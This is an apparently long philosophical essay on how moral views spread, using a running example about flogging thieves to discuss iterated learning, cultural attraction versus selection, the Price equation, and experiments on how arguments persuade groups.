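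Suppose everyone in a chain starts 75% confident that flogging is wrong. Each learner hears one remark from the previous person, and people's remarks go against their own view about 9.2% of the time, perhaps because they are joking or being polite. A learner becomes 97% confident that flogging is wrong after a remark against it, and 23% confident after a remark in favour of it. Averaging over the two possible remarks, a learner taught by a defender of flogging has about a 30% chance of becoming an opponent, and a learner taught by an opponent has a 90% chance. These are the numbers in the matrix above, so the chain settles at 75% opponents, which matches the prior.

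Griffiths and Kalish proved that this is no coincidence. If the chance that a teacher holds each view already equals the prior, the teacher's remarks have the overall probabilities *P*(*d*), and the chance that the learner adopts *h* is

Σ *P*(*h* | *d*)*P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*)

summed over everything the teacher might say. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there, and a chain that starts anywhere else moves towards it. The first speaker affects the next few people, but the prior has a new effect on every learner in the chain. In the example, the gap between the current probability and 75% shrinks by 40% at each step. If each learner heard ten remarks instead of one, the chain would move more slowly but finish in the same place.

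This result is rather discouraging for moral argument. However good the first person's argument was, only what later learners were already inclined to believe survives in the long run. But the prior covers everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a view, including knowledge from other parts of life, so it need not be a prejudice. People who know a lot about punishment might start from a very reasonable prior. And if every learner could consult the court ledgers as well as the previous person, the ledgers would influence each step just as the prior does.

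Experiments with people have found similar drift in simpler material. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had people learn how one quantity depends on another, then used each person's answers to teach the next. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI models, the chains reached a straight, rising line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started with. Xu and colleagues began with random pairings of invented words and colours. Acerbi and Mesoudi write that, over 13 generations, the words came to divide up the colours much as real languages do. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* says such experiments show where culture would settle "in the absence of forces analogous to selection".

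### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires everyone to have the same prior and to learn and speak in the same way. Learners must know how likely someone with each view is to make each remark, and the chain must be able to move between the views. If opponents and defenders never said anything the other side might say, the first person's view would last for ever. Each learner must also learn from only one person. Griffiths and Kalish show that the share of people who hold each view also settles at the prior in a very large population, provided each person learns from one randomly chosen member. Holders of each view must also teach the same number of learners on average.

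Sampling matters most, because the chain can settle elsewhere if learners instead adopt whichever view they now think most probable. In the flogging example, such learners would go along with whatever remark they heard, because a 75% prior is too weak to outweigh it. Each view would then lose 9.2% of its learners, and the chain would settle at 50% rather than at the prior's 75%. Now suppose half of all remarks are small talk that reveals nothing about the speaker's view. Learners who hear small talk fall back on their prior and choose "flogging is wrong" every time, so the chain settles at 92%. It would also settle at 92% if the prior were only 51%. Learners of this kind can therefore turn a very slight leaning into near-unanimity, and the outcome depends on how much they hear and how clear it is. Samplers would end up at the prior, whether 75% or 51%, with or without the small talk.

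The assumption that each learner has a single teacher is also unrealistic for most towns. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) modelled samplers who heard three utterances, each from a randomly chosen person. The prior gave one of two grammars a probability of 60%. If more than about 45% of the population started with this favoured grammar, 98% ended up with it. If fewer did, the other grammar took over. When each learner heard all three utterances from one person, 60% of the population ended up with the favoured grammar, as the theorem predicts. Smith points out that learners who must choose a single grammar after hearing a mixed sample behave as conformists, so the outcome depends on the starting point, as it did in Henrich's model.

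People also differ in their priors, and Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) note in *When Extremists Win* that it is often unreasonable to assume otherwise. A person who is nearly certain that thieves deserve flogging will hardly respond to what the previous person said, but will still influence the next person. A few such people could therefore greatly affect where a chain goes.

### Selection or attraction

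Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd answered Sperber with a model in which rebuilding is common but selection still determines the outcome. In the model, some people think the moon is a being with wishes, and others think it is a big rock. Mixed ideas are possible but unstable, so learners who hear one move towards whichever extreme is closer. If people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who think the moon is a rock, the whole population ends up thinking so. Strong attractors reduce a continuous range of ideas to two stable ones, and selection can then act on those two as if people were copying them.

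The result depends on two assumptions that Claidière and Sperber rejected. The first is that the view people prefer to learn is an attractor. If people instead prefer to learn from those with mixed ideas about the moon, the population moves to whichever extreme is closer to those mixed ideas, so both selection and attraction affect the outcome. The second is that nobody crosses from one attractor to the other. If people sometimes do, selection doesn't necessarily determine the outcome.

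The flogging matrix shows how much difference such crossings make. In the first section's arithmetic, a 13% advantage turned a tenth of the community into a large majority. Here, if each defender teaches 1.13 learners while each opponent still teaches one, the final share of opponents falls only from 75% to 71%. Each defender would have to teach two learners for the community to end up evenly split.

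Acerbi and Mesoudi think that the two camps mostly study different parts of the same process. They treat pure copying and pure rebuilding as ends of a continuum, and where a given kind of culture falls on it as an empirical question. Baby names are near the copying end, because parents usually choose an existing name and leave it unchanged. The story of Cinderella is nearer the other end, because people hardly ever tell it in the same words twice. Tying a Windsor knot is closer to copying, because someone who gets one of the ten steps wrong ends up without a proper knot and with little idea of what went wrong.

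Acerbi and Mesoudi object more strongly to how broad the word "attraction" has become. Claidière and his co-authors define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase over time, and they regard selection as a special case of attraction. By that definition, "flogging is wrong" is an attractor whether it spreads because people rebuild other views into it or because they copy it exactly from a judge they admire. Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that this makes attraction another name for cultural evolution, whose various forms already have names and models. They would use the word only for rebuilding.

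This seems right, although the matrix is useful for comparing the forces. Buskell finds four meanings of "attractor" in the literature, and a model of smoking by Claidière and Sperber shows that something can be an attractor in one sense but not in another. Smokers in the model prefer to learn from people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, but rebuild what they learn towards either a lighter habit or one of 25 a day. If the preference is strong enough, most people end up smoking about ten. Ten is then an attractor in the sense that people cluster there, even though they don't rebuild their habits towards it.

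Acerbi and Mesoudi also claim that attraction in the narrow sense is just guided variation. Buskell disagrees, because in guided variation people copy something first and alter it later, while Sperber thinks they alter it as they learn it. That difference matters to a psychologist, but it would not show up in a yearly count of opponents. The flogging matrix changes *p* by 0.4(0.75 − *p*) at each step, which is the guided variation formula, *a*(*H* − *p*), with *a* = 0.4 and *H* = 0.75.

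Whether people copy a view or rebuild it can also depend on how closely one looks. The plot of Cinderella survives from one telling to the next while the sentences change. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a case where most of the words survived but the moral claim changed. It comes from a study of messages that social media users had to copy and paste by hand, in which about 11% of the copies contained a change. One message said that no one should die because they can't afford health insurance, and some conservatives changed it to say that no one should die because the government is involved with health care.

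"Flogging is wrong" is short enough for people to pass on intact, but the clerk's argument for it is too long. Researchers who asked people each year only whether they oppose flogging could therefore record 700 faithful copies of one view. If they also asked why, they might find that hardly any of the 700 people had kept the argument they first heard.

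## Is persuasion a form of selection?

The clerk who reads aloud from the court ledgers wants to change people's minds. If he succeeds, opposition to flogging grows, and an evolutionary theorist can describe that growth with the same formula as the spread of a memorable joke or a basketball player's haircut. It is less clear whether the formula accounts for what matters in persuasion.

Memeticists and some philosophers of science hold that persuasion is selection, with hearers determining which arguments spread as predators and climate determine which animals survive. Their critics answer that people construct arguments on purpose and revise them for reasons, while mutations occur regardless of what an animal needs. Another objection, suggested by Sperber's work, is that a hearer who follows an argument works out her own belief instead of taking over the speaker's. Selection and reasoning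 may also both occur, with selection describing changes in a population and reasoning describing how its members form their beliefs. This last answer seems the best, but it isn't much use without a way to tell whether the reasons made a difference.

### Hearers as the environment

Hearers accept some arguments, reject or forget others, and repeat some of those they accept. *The Selfish Gene* (1976) includes the example of a scientist who hears or reads about a good idea, so Dawkins meant memetics to cover careful thinkers as well as people humming tunes.

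Others described inquiry in a similar way. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows when people make conjectures and then try to refute them. The Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on systems theory, interprets his rule that scientific theories must be falsifiable to mean that they must be able to undergo selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea more widely. According to Stein and Lipton (1989), he began with three kinds of fit: animals suit their surroundings, what we see matches what is there, and scientific theories match the world. He explained all three by "blind variation and selective retention", in which variants arise without foresight about which will work, and the ones that work remain.

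Kronfeldner (2009) explains in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* that Campbell arranged these processes in layers. An animal can explore by moving about, which is slow and dangerous. An animal with eyes can explore from a distance, and one that can think can try out a move without making it. On this view, a debate about flogging is a low-risk experiment, because the town can consider what would happen without flogging before ending it.

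The philosopher David Hull used the concept of fitness to explain how scientists compete and cooperate. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that even people's ideas of what is rational are local and evolve.

Selectionists can easily word these claims so that nothing could prove them wrong. Campbell wrote that real gains in knowledge must go beyond what anyone could foresee, and are in that sense blind. But someone who could foresee the answer would already know it, so any real gain would be blind in this sense. *Without Miracles* concedes that a theory stated this way may be true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried, but adds that selectionists can also make claims that could turn out false.

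A bigger difficulty is that selection may not lead to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* notes that biological evolution produces diversity, while most accounts of science expect free inquiry to converge on the truth. If hearers are only an environment that selects arguments, different audiences will favour different arguments, just as different islands favour different beaks, and the arguments that survive need not be sound. Popper wanted both selection and progress towards the truth, but the encyclopedia says he combined them "uneasily". So audiences probably do filter arguments, but that doesn't tell us which qualities they select for.

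### Arguments made on purpose

In 1999, Fracchia and Lewontin attacked evolutionary theories of culture, asking how anyone could count things like the idea of monotheism or find laws for how people inherit it. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, the geneticist Marcus Feldman replied by defending smaller, observable units of culture. "Flogging is wrong" is roughly such a unit, since we can ask people whether they agree with it. Fracchia and Lewontin also complained that evolutionary theories leave out power. If the judge threatened to fine anyone who defended flogging, the yearly counts might look the same as they would after a good debate. This objection is a fair warning about the counts, but it is not specifically about reasons.

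Kronfeldner's objection is more precise, although her subject is how scientists think of new hypotheses. In biology, mutation is undirected, meaning the chance of a mutation doesn't depend on whether it would be useful. She borrows a definition of directed mutation from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that variant A changes into variant B, and *v* the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if *u* is greater than *v* because B is fitter than A. The inequality alone is not enough, since some mutations are more common than others for reasons unrelated to usefulness.

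Kronfeldner argues that new ideas are directed because the factors that produce an idea overlap with those that select it, which she calls coupling. For example, the chemist August Kekulé already knew a good deal about benzene when he proposed that its molecule is a ring. That knowledge both led him towards the idea and helped him judge it afterwards.

Persuasion seems to involve even more coupling. The clerk expects someone to ask whether fines deter thieves, so he looks up the fines. He drops his weakest argument before anyone hears it. His listeners' readiness to accept an argument therefore makes him more likely to offer it. But a swindler's arguments are also coupled to what his audience will believe, and he doesn't care whether they are sound. So the fact that people design their arguments does not show that good reasons persuade their listeners.

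Directed variation doesn't rule out selection either. Godfrey-Smith argued that selection can act on variation that is already biased. Hearers can still select among arguments as long as some arguments fail. Kronfeldner accepts that this is selection in a wide sense, and *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) also argues that directed variation doesn't invalidate theories of cultural evolution.

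Kronfeldner thinks this defence greatly weakens the claim that persuasion is selection. If the claim only means that some arguments fail, it is true but explains very little.

Some selectionists have therefore tried to keep a closer analogy with biology. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, and later the psychologist Dean Simonton, suggested that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas blindly and only the promising ones reach awareness. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Seifert and colleagues that count against this. If people solve problems by shuffling ideas during a break, a longer break should help, but the length of the break alone made no difference. People had more insights when they had got stuck before the break and then happened to come across a useful clue. Hidden shuffling may still occur, but these results leave little reason to assume it.

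Stein and Lipton give a better reply, that guidance is itself a product of earlier selection. Evolution also has to build on what is already there, so an animal with half a wing is much more likely to have descendants with wings than with arms. In the same way, earlier successes limit what a scientist will think of next. Kronfeldner agrees that knowledge limits people in this way, but she points out that the knowledge a scientist uses to judge a new belief came from earlier selection among beliefs and also helps to produce the new one. The tree a giraffe feeds from, by contrast, did not come from earlier selection among giraffes. We can still call persuasion selection, but it is an unusual kind, because the beliefs being judged and the knowledge used to judge them have a common history.

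### Conclusions worked out afresh

Claidière and his co-authors distinguish between behaviour that people use as a model and behaviour that triggers a response in them. Laughter is contagious, for example, but nobody learns how to laugh from the person who laughed first. Claidière and his colleagues would call the second laugh a new production rather than a copy.

An argument can work like this too. Suppose the woman who keeps a court's accounts already thinks that needless pain is wrong. A defender of flogging jokes to her that they might as well compare the whip with the fines. She does, and concludes that the flogging should stop. She can't have copied this conclusion from him, because he doesn't believe it.

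This describes fairly well what it takes to follow any argument. A student can copy a proof by memorising it, but she understands it only when she sees for herself why each step follows. On this account, the hearer does the reasoning, using material the speaker supplies.

People can rebuild an argument without reasoning, though. Sperber and Claidière note that people often remember a new idea as just a version of one they already know. A man used to complaints about taxes might hear the clerk's argument, rebuild it as a worse one, and go home saying that flogging costs too much.

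Rebuilding would rule out selection only if what hearers came to believe had nothing to do with what they heard. If people who hear the clerk are more likely to become opponents than people who hear his rival, hearers still resemble their sources to some extent, and that is all the inheritance Lewontin's conditions require. Hearers can choose between arguments and also rebuild the ones they choose, so it should be possible to ask how much choosing and rebuilding each contribute.

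### The Price equation

George Price devised an equation that divides an evolutionary change in this way. El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, developed a version for culture, and Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses it to examine when cultural change is due to selection. The equation is

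*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is 1 for a sound argument and 0 for an unsound one, so the average, *z̄*, is the share of arguments that are sound. *w* is the number of times people repeat an argument, and *w̄* is its average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if people repeat sound arguments more often than unsound ones. The last term measures how much arguments change between one telling and the next, giving more weight to those people repeat more often.

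Suppose 100 arguments about punishment are circulating in the town, and 40 of them are sound. People repeat each sound argument 1.5 times on average and each unsound one once. When they repeat a sound argument, they garble it 10% of the time, which makes it unsound. When they repeat an unsound one, they repair it 20% of the time. For example, someone who hears that flogging turns thieves violent might remember that fined thieves turned violent just as often, and say instead that flogging does no more good than a fine.

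| | Sound | Unsound | Total | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments at the start | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Repetitions, before any changes | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| After garbling | 54 | 66 | 120 | 0.45 |
| After repair | 66 | 54 | 120 | 0.55 |

The share rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Selection adds 0.10, garbling takes away 0.05, and repair adds 0.10. The equation gives the same result. The average number of repetitions, *w̄*, is 1.2. The covariance is the average of *wz* minus the product of the two averages:

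Cov(*w*, *z*) = 0.4 × 1.5 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.12

The term for changes has a negative part from garbling and a positive part from repair:

E(*w*Δ*z*) = 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 = −0.06 + 0.12 = 0.06

Dividing these by 1.2 gives +0.10 for selection and +0.05 for garbling and repair together. So hearers in this town improve the stock of arguments as much by correcting bad ones as by preferring good ones. Opposition to flogging hasn't necessarily grown, because sound arguments might support either side.

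Nettle stresses that the equation is an identity. It restates a change that has already happened, and it can't predict the next one without further assumptions about the future. If the rates in the example stayed the same, the share of sound arguments would eventually settle at 80%. It would settle at 70% if hearers stopped repairing arguments, and at about 67% if they kept repairing them but repeated all arguments equally often. If hearers stopped repairing arguments and also repeated them all equally often, garbling would eventually eliminate the sound ones.

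A trend alone therefore can't show that selection caused it. Nettle simulated 20 generations of 1,000 singers, in which each singer learned from five in the generation before. In the first simulation, learners preferred simple songs. In the second, they chose their teachers at random, but forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they copied the singers with the most complicated songs, but forgot so much that their own songs were simpler anyway. Songs became simpler in all three, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection favoured simplicity in the first, was absent from the second and favoured complexity in the third. The rise in the share of sound arguments from 0.40 to 0.55 could likewise have happened in a town where people preferred unsound ones. If they repeated each unsound argument 1.5 times and each sound one once, and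 still garbled 10% of the sound ones, they would need to repair about 39% of the unsound ones to produce the same rise.

In genetics, biologists can usually ignore the term for changes, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are not biased towards what is useful. Nettle thinks nobody can safely ignore it for culture, because people rarely copy just for the sake of it.

Lewens argues that in culture it is also hard to separate how many descendants an item has from how closely they resemble it. In the example, suppose the people who made the 12 repairs had also heard a sound argument earlier, and it helped them see the mistake. We could then count those 12 repetitions as descendants of the sound arguments, which would give the 40 sound arguments 72 descendants and the 60 unsound ones 48. Selection would now add 0.20, repair would add nothing, and garbling would still take away 0.05.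 The total and the events in the town would be the same, but half of the positive effect would count as selection instead of repair. When people draw on several sources, whether they chose a good argument or rebuilt a bad one depends partly on how we count descendants, so the dispute between selectionists and Sperber looks less deep than it first appeared.

### What hearers respond to

The equation also doesn't show why people repeated sound arguments more often. Suppose the judge made 20 of the 40 sound arguments and none of the unsound ones, and people repeat everything the judge says twice and everything else once. Sound arguments then get 1.5 repetitions on average and unsound ones get 1, as before. But nobody in the audience is paying attention to soundness, and they would have repeated an unsound argument twice too if the judge had made it.

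Sober illustrates this with a toy in which balls fall through holes that let only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls get there. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones. Similarly, the town with the judge has selection *of* sound arguments, but selection *for* the judge's arguments.

In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1993) tries to distinguish good filters for ideas from bad ones. He compares religious faith to a computer virus but argues that science is not one. Useful programs spread because people evaluate and recommend them, while a virus spreads because it contains an instruction to copy it. Scientific ideas also undergo selection, but under strict rules that favour virtues such as testability, evidence, precision and consistency. Epidemiology can describe how a good scientific theory spread, but the theory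 succeeded for good reasons. He thinks people hold a religious faith because their parents passed it on to them, and would have believed something else if they had been born in a different place.

Dawkins is right that selection can spread two ideas for very different reasons. But his argument doesn't separate science from religion as neatly as he wants, because most people's scientific beliefs also depend on where and when they were born. Lewens points out that many schoolchildren know that DNA is a double helix because someone taught them, while Newton and Darwin didn't know it. These children differ from children taught a religion in that their teachers' teachers learned about the double helix from scientists who would have dropped the idea if the X-ray images had ruled it out.

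Dawkins also says that religious believers don't consider evidence, consistency or similar standards. Yet he ends with the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who gave up the Catholic priesthood because he could no longer tolerate what Dawkins calls its contradictions. If that was his reason, consistency did matter to Kenny's religious beliefs, even if it took three decades. *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?* (1994) objects that Dawkins downplays truth and logic in the survival of theories, and that the signs of infection he lists are either weak protection against criticism or "quite virtuous". The objection seems unfair to his account of science but fair to his account of religion. His distinction works better for particular beliefs and the people who hold them than for whole institutions.

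Only part of his list applies to moral arguments, which people can check for consistency and factual accuracy but can't settle by measurement.

### Would a bad argument have done as well?

We need to know whether people's adoption of a view depended on the soundness of the argument for it. We can test this by replacing the argument with a bad one, keeping the conclusion, speaker and length the same, and seeing whether the view still spreads.

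Suppose the judge reads out figures from the ledgers showing that fined thieves steal again no more often than flogged ones. He concludes that the town should stop flogging, and 50 of his 100 listeners come to agree. In the bad version of the speech, the figures show that fined thieves steal again twice as often as flogged ones, but he draws the same conclusion. We can also imagine the clerk giving each speech, since nobody particularly admires him. The table shows how many of the 100 listeners would be persuaded in each case, depending on why they changed their minds.

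| Why people adopted the view | Judge, good argument (what happened) | Judge, bad argument | Clerk, good argument | Clerk, bad argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the argument | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| For the judge's standing | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| For both, and either was enough | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| For both, and neither was enough | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first column is the same in every row, so a count of new opponents can't show which row describes the town.

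If people adopted the view because of the argument, the bad version would have failed. This is a case of reasoning, since each listener compared the figures, saw that flogging did no more good than a fine, and changed her mind because of that. It is also a case of selection, because Lewontin's three conditions hold. Opponents won people over at a higher rate than defenders because listeners responded to the figures, just as fast rabbits do better than slow ones because foxes catch the slow ones. A listener who says she changed her mind because of the ledgers and a theorist who says opposition grew because it had an advantage are both right. They are describing the same cause, provided that reasons can be causes, as Davidson thought.

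If people adopted the view because of the judge's standing, there was just as much selection but hardly any reasoning among the listeners. The judge may still have reasoned. If he would have kept quiet had the ledgers shown that fines don't work, then the spread of the view depended on the ledgers through him. We can apply the test to the audience by having the judge read out a bad argument, and to the judge by changing the ledgers and seeing what he says. An audience that accepts the bad argument can still end up with well-supported views if the person it follows responds to the evidence, but it has no protection if he stops reading the ledgers.

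The mixed cases show that it isn't enough to ask whether the view would have spread with a bad argument. When either the argument or the judge's standing would have been enough, the judge could have spread the view with a bad argument, but the clerk could have persuaded the same 50 people with the good one, so the judge's standing hid the argument's effect. When people needed both, the judge would have failed with a bad argument, and the clerk would have persuaded hardly anyone with the good one. Real audiences are probably a mixture of all four rows, with some people following the figures and others deferring to the judge.

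How the argument is bad also matters. In the example, listeners could notice the flaw because the figures pointed the wrong way. If the clerk had forged the ledgers instead, the figures would look just as good as before, and 50 people would still change their minds. They would have reasoned well from a false premise, so their reasoning couldn't reveal that the argument was unsound. Hearers respond to how good an argument looks to them. Whether sound arguments look better to them depends partly on how honest the people supplying the evidence are, as well as on how intelligent the hearers are.

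This is also the best reply to Kronfeldner's charge of triviality. The claim that a bad argument would have persuaded 5 people instead of 50 could have turned out to be false, so it is informative in a way that the claim that some arguments fail is not.

### Standards that spread by selection

The test assumes that hearers can recognise a good argument, but their standards for arguments also came from somewhere.

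Imagine a town where people accept an argument about punishment only if it correctly quotes what their grandparents said about it. They apply this rule carefully, so 50 out of 100 people agree with a speaker who quotes the grandparents accurately, and only 5 agree with one who misquotes them. These people clearly respond to differences between arguments, but they aren't responding to soundness unless their rule would survive inspection, which it probably wouldn't.

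The rule might have spread because people scolded anyone who ignored it, or because obedient children stayed in the town and taught it to their own children. Once it is common, it protects itself, much as blind faith does in Dawkins's account, since every argument against it fails to quote the grandparents. In Kronfeldner's giraffe example, selection among giraffes did not produce the trees, so the giraffes' failure to reach the leaves can't make the trees easier to reach. A town's own arguments, however, have helped shape its standards.

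Toulmin accepted that standards of rationality are local and evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical position that few have shared, because it seems to mean giving up the idea that inquiry progresses toward anything. If every standard is only what happened to survive, then neither the town that quotes its grandparents nor the town that reads its ledgers has the better standard.

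A standard can spread by selection and still be good, so that conclusion is too quick. Natural selection also produced our eyes, and we trust them because animals that saw badly tended to leave fewer offspring. We can likewise ask whether a standard for arguments would have spread if it had been bad at picking out sound ones. The rule "check the records before you believe a claim about thieves" might have spread because shopkeepers who followed it lost less money. If the records had been worthless, the rule would have saved them nothing and would not have spread, whereas the grandparents rule would have spread whatever the grandparents had said.

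So the counterfactual test also works for standards, at least factual ones, but it works less well for moral standards. Shopkeepers lose money when they are wrong about thieves, but it is hard to say what a town loses when it is wrong about how much pain a theft deserves. The town might flog thieves for centuries and still prosper. A moral realist can still say that the town's standards would have spread whether or not they were correct, and will find that worrying. Someone who follows Mackie will deny that there are any moral facts for the standards to match.

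Both can ask whether people would keep a standard after learning how it spread, although people have to answer using other standards that they also learned from someone. This works only if they have more than one standard, and people usually have several, picked up in different places. The same people who quote their grandparents about flogging may check the baker's weights, and may object when a neighbour breaks a rule that he enforces on everyone else. One of them could ask why punishment is the only subject on which nobody looks at the records. The others may not listen, and what they end up with may not be better. According to the encyclopedia, Campbell wanted evolutionary accounts to describe how people come to know things, and left it to traditional philosophy to say how they ought to reason. A history of the grandparents rule could show the town that the rule would have spread even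 if it were a bad one, but people would still have to decide what to put in its place.

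## When argument spreads the better answer in human groups

A town that judges arguments by a bad standard can improve only if people sometimes accept good arguments they would rather reject. Experiments on reasoning give some reason for pessimism. For example, if every card with a vowel also has an even number, then a card without an even number has no vowel. On average, about 40% of people fail to draw conclusions of this kind.

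The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think such tests take reasoning out of the setting it suits. In *Why do humans reason?*, they argue for the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade each other and to judge other people's attempts at persuasion.

### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

They use "reasoning" to mean reaching a conclusion while paying attention to the reasons for it, which is only a small part of thinking. They use its "function" to mean the effect that explains why the ability evolved and lasted. Human feet, for example, can run, but their shape is better suited to walking, which suggests that walking is their main function.

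They start from the fact that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it. Speakers can often gain by lying, so listeners who believed everything would do better to stop listening. But if listeners rejected whatever they didn't already believe, they would miss a lot of useful information. Arguments help because even a speaker whom nobody trusts can begin with premises the listener already accepts, then show that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion.

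If this is right, people should reason better in a debate than alone, and they should mostly look for arguments on their own side. This second tendency, confirmation bias, looks like a defect if reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs. But it can save work in a debate, because each side searches for its own best arguments and checks the other's. It does harm when everyone already agrees, because nobody checks the shared arguments and the group tends to become more fixed in its view.

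The best evidence comes from puzzles with a provable answer. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." About 10% get it right alone, but in some experiments about 80% did so after working in groups. According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most people gave up their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, which suggests they weren't simply following whoever seemed cleverest. Intelligence also correlates only modestly with solving the task, at 0.33.

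Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but says people came to use it for reflection and important decisions too. That seems plausible, and it doesn't contradict the group results. How well people judge arguments now matters more to the spread of moral views than why their ancestors began judging them.

### Epistemic vigilance

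In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess the speaker's competence and honesty, while others check whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Since medical training takes many years, you have to doubt either what Lucy said or your belief that Gil is a doctor. You will probably reject whichever you were less sure of.

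People can trust each other while staying vigilant in this sense, just as they can walk through crowds without fear of collisions partly because everyone watches where others are going. Kourken Michaelian has questioned whether listeners' vigilance does much to keep communication reliable. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that it does, because speakers who expect listeners to check what they say have a reason to be honest.

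Mercier now prefers the term "open vigilance". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that this vigilance mainly lets people accept more of what others tell them. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to where something is, since they have little reason to trust each other's signals. He thinks people today are more often too stubborn than too gullible. Those who believe a conspiracy theory, for instance, have usually heard the correct account and rejected it.

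Vigilance works less well across a whole population. When ten neighbours tell a newcomer that flogging deters thieves, their agreement is strong evidence if each has read the court ledgers, but little better than a single report if they all heard it from the judge. Sperber and colleagues suspect that people notice a shared source when it is obvious in conversation, but mostly miss it on a larger scale. Courts and scientific journals can partly make up for this by organising the checking of claims.

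### An answer that spreads only when people talk

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether a correct answer can spread through a fairly large group when it looks wrong to most people. In one of their two puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

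In the other puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

The researchers put 226 first-year students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked alone and wrote down five answers over about four minutes. Students in six groups could then talk to up to eight neighbours each, while those in the other six could only show each other their answers. All the students kept recording an answer every minute.

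When students could talk, the correct answer spread from neighbour to neighbour. In one group, 2 of 14 students had it at the start, and in another, 3 of 24 did, although many of those who were wrong had rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. The estimated odds of a correct answer grew about 2.5-fold every minute on both puzzles when students talked. In the silent groups, the odds grew by about 16% a minute on the bat-and-ball puzzle and 2% on the other. Seeing other people's answers without discussing them did not make students improve any faster than they had alone.

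In one of the groups that talked, nobody had found the answer before discussion began, and nobody found it afterwards. Argument here worked like content bias, which cannot favour a view that no one holds. But in other experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite, several people were each partly right, and the group put together an answer that none of them had.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

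### Persuading someone who can persuade others

Most arguments reach people through a speech or a page, with no chance to reply. Claidière and colleagues therefore ran written chains with 423 people online, using the Linda puzzle. Each person gave an answer, read an argument for the correct answer by someone in the previous generation, and could then change their answer and write an argument for the next generation. The arguments persuaded people about as often in the eighth generation as near the start.

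In every generation of the chains, however, the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments from people who had begun with the wrong answer. So people who were persuaded can write arguments as good as the ones that persuaded them, but we don't know how good an argument would be after eight retellings without this filtering.

The researchers measured influence effectiveness, the share of people with the wrong answer who switch to the right one after reading an argument. They also measured transmission effectiveness, the share who switch and can give a complete argument for their new answer. If 50 people come to oppose flogging after the clerk's reading but can't explain why, he has influenced them but may not have recruited any new advocates.

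A further experiment with 295 people compared complete arguments with fragments such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true."

| Argument received | Switched to the right answer | Switched and wrote a complete argument |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50% | 33% |
| Incomplete | 22% | 15% |

The incomplete arguments persuaded only 26 people, but 18 of them, or 69%, wrote a complete argument afterwards. They can't have copied the missing steps, so they must have worked them out themselves, much as one would expect from Sperber's account of communication. This would count as repair in the Price equation. But the puzzle contains everything a reader needs to fill the gaps, whereas someone who remembers half of the clerk's figures can't work out the other half by reasoning about punishment.

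Claidière and colleagues also modelled a population in which each generation has 1,000 new people. A tenth of them find the correct argument alone. The others hear *n* arguments from the previous generation, and if at least one is correct, they have a chance *T* of adopting it and being able to pass it on. If *p* is the share who have the correct argument, the next share is

*p′* = 0.1 + 0.9*T*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

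With *T* at 0.5, the share settles at about 18% when people hear one argument and about half when they hear three. With *T* at the 33% in the table, it settles at about 14% with one argument and 29% with three. Hearing several people therefore makes a large difference, even when each argument is fairly hard to follow. The model also assumes that nobody abandons the right answer because of a bad argument, which is reasonable for a logic puzzle but optimistic for a dispute about punishment.

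### Majorities and authorities

Conformity had little effect in these experiments. Some people learned that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had given a particular answer, and none of them changed their mind. When people also read an argument for each side, 62% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer if the majority supported it, and 47% if the majority opposed it. The experiment was too small to show whether that gap was more than chance. Real neighbours may also have more influence than 50 strangers on the internet, who can't show disapproval.

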